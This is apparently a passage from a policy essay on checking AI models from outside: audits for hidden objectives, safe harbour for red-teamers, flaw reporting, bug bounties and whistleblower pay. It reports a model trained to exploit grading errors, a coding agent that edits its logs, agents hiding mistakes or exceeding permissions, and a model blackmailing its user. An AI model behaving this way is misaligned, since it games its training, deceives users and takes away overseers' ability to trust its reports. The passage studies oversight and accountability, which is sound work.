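A model's hidden tendencies can't be checked as reliably by repeat measurement as a smokestack's emissions can, because a second evaluator may be fooled in the same way as the first, especially if the model recognises the test.

Auditors could instead practise on a model whose hidden aim somebody already knows. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to get high scores by exploiting errors in the software that graded it during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the aim, to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could query the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

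One model and four teams are a small sample, and a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Still, a regulator could set auditors an exercise like this before trusting them with a real model, much as the Gujarat engineers tested the auditors as well as the plants. The failed team's experience is also relevant to what an audit contract should require. The limited access METR had to Mythos 5.2 would probably be too little for an auditor looking for hidden aims. The EU Code requires more access. Under METR's template, outside evaluators get the most capable versions of a model, including its reasoning and versions with few safeguards. They may not get this access if the developer judges the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a judgement that outsiders might want to check.

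### Protecting researchers nobody hired

A third approach is to let people test models without first being chosen by a company. People who do this now risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued. One academic lab lost its account after its red-teaming broke OpenAI's terms of use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules about disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. This second protection is important because lawsuits are rare, while a suspension can end a project the day the company notices the research. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so companies would not have to decide alone who qualifies.

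The same group's *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. These ideas borrow from software security, but "flaw" is broader than a security hole and can include bad behaviour that occurs without an attacker.

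A centre like this would help in a case like the bank's, where lawyers kept quiet about a coding agent that edits its logs. An independent researcher who found the same thing could reach the developer, the bank and every other customer with one report. Some tricks and tendencies also carry over from one company's model to another's, but developers have little reason to warn their rivals.

The EU Code already includes a form of safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favoured legal protection for outside evaluators.

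Companies worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. The conditions of safe harbour deal with this fairly well, since anyone who steals customers' data or sells an attack loses the protection. A more serious limitation is that independent researchers may not look for alignment failures even when the company no longer controls the scope, because academics are also drawn to what is easy to measure. Safe harbour also does nothing for models that a company uses only internally.

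### What bug bounties buy

Bounties can steer researchers toward particular findings by paying for them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares what three developers offered. Its figures seem to predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the terms may have changed.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Agents that exceed their permissions, mislead users about their actions, or do harm after an attacker plants instructions | Disallowed content | From $250 |
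| OpenAI, biology | One method that gets a model to answer all five forbidden questions | Other failures | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, biology | New methods that draw out detailed harmful information | Other failures | Up to $35,000 |
| Google | "Rogue actions", leaked data, stolen models, phishing | Content that breaks its policies, and hallucinations | Up to $20,000 |

The rewards companies offer for finding flaws are evidence against the suspicion about brand risk. Offensive replies are the failures that strangers can find most easily and post most damagingly, yet OpenAI and Google both refuse to pay for reports of them. OpenAI says such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Cost is probably another reason, since a company that paid $250 for every rude reply would receive an enormous number of them. People already post these replies for free, so the company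 learns about them anyway.

The programmes may cover some alignment failures. An agent that exceeds its permissions, or misleads a user about what it is doing, could qualify for OpenAI's reward even if no attacker is involved. Google's "rogue actions" category might also cover cases without an attacker, though its example involves planted instructions and it requires a clear security impact. None of the listed programmes offers a reward specifically for an AI that schemes against its overseers. The forum post recommends adding one and gives the example of a model that blackmails its user.

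OpenAI's rules would make it hard to claim a reward for such a finding. A flaw normally has to be reproducible at least half the time, although the company may accept a less reliable one if its impact is high. This threshold is a sensible way to exclude flukes in ordinary software, but deception may depend on the details of a long task. An agent that hides its mistakes once in 200 attempts could do so thousands of times a day across all its users. Under a better rule for rare behaviour, the developer would pay for a complete record that it can verify, and pay more if the researcher can also show how often the behaviour happens.

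Low rewards are also a problem. OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six findings, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. A researcher who spends 100 hours on a search with a 5% chance of success can expect to earn about 12 cents an hour if the reward is $250, and $12.50 an hour if it is $25,000. The programme may have rewarded so few findings because OpenAI's agents were already fairly robust, the most likely explanation according to the post, or because few people with the right skills looked. OpenAI didn't publish which reports it had rejected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

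If a developer raised the reward for finding scheming, bounty hunters could build artificial situations in which almost any model behaves badly, then claim they had discovered a hidden tendency. A judge would have to decide whether the model had deceived its overseers or was playing the role it had been given. Researchers had the same problem interpreting Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, but a bounty hunter would also have a financial reason to argue that the model had been deceptive.

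Employees may be the most useful witnesses to a cover-up, because outsiders can't see an AI's work on an internal safety project. SB 53 protects employees who handle critical safety risks when they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't pay them for reporting, whereas the US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's largest penalty for a single violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which probably wouldn't make up for losing a career at a frontier developer.
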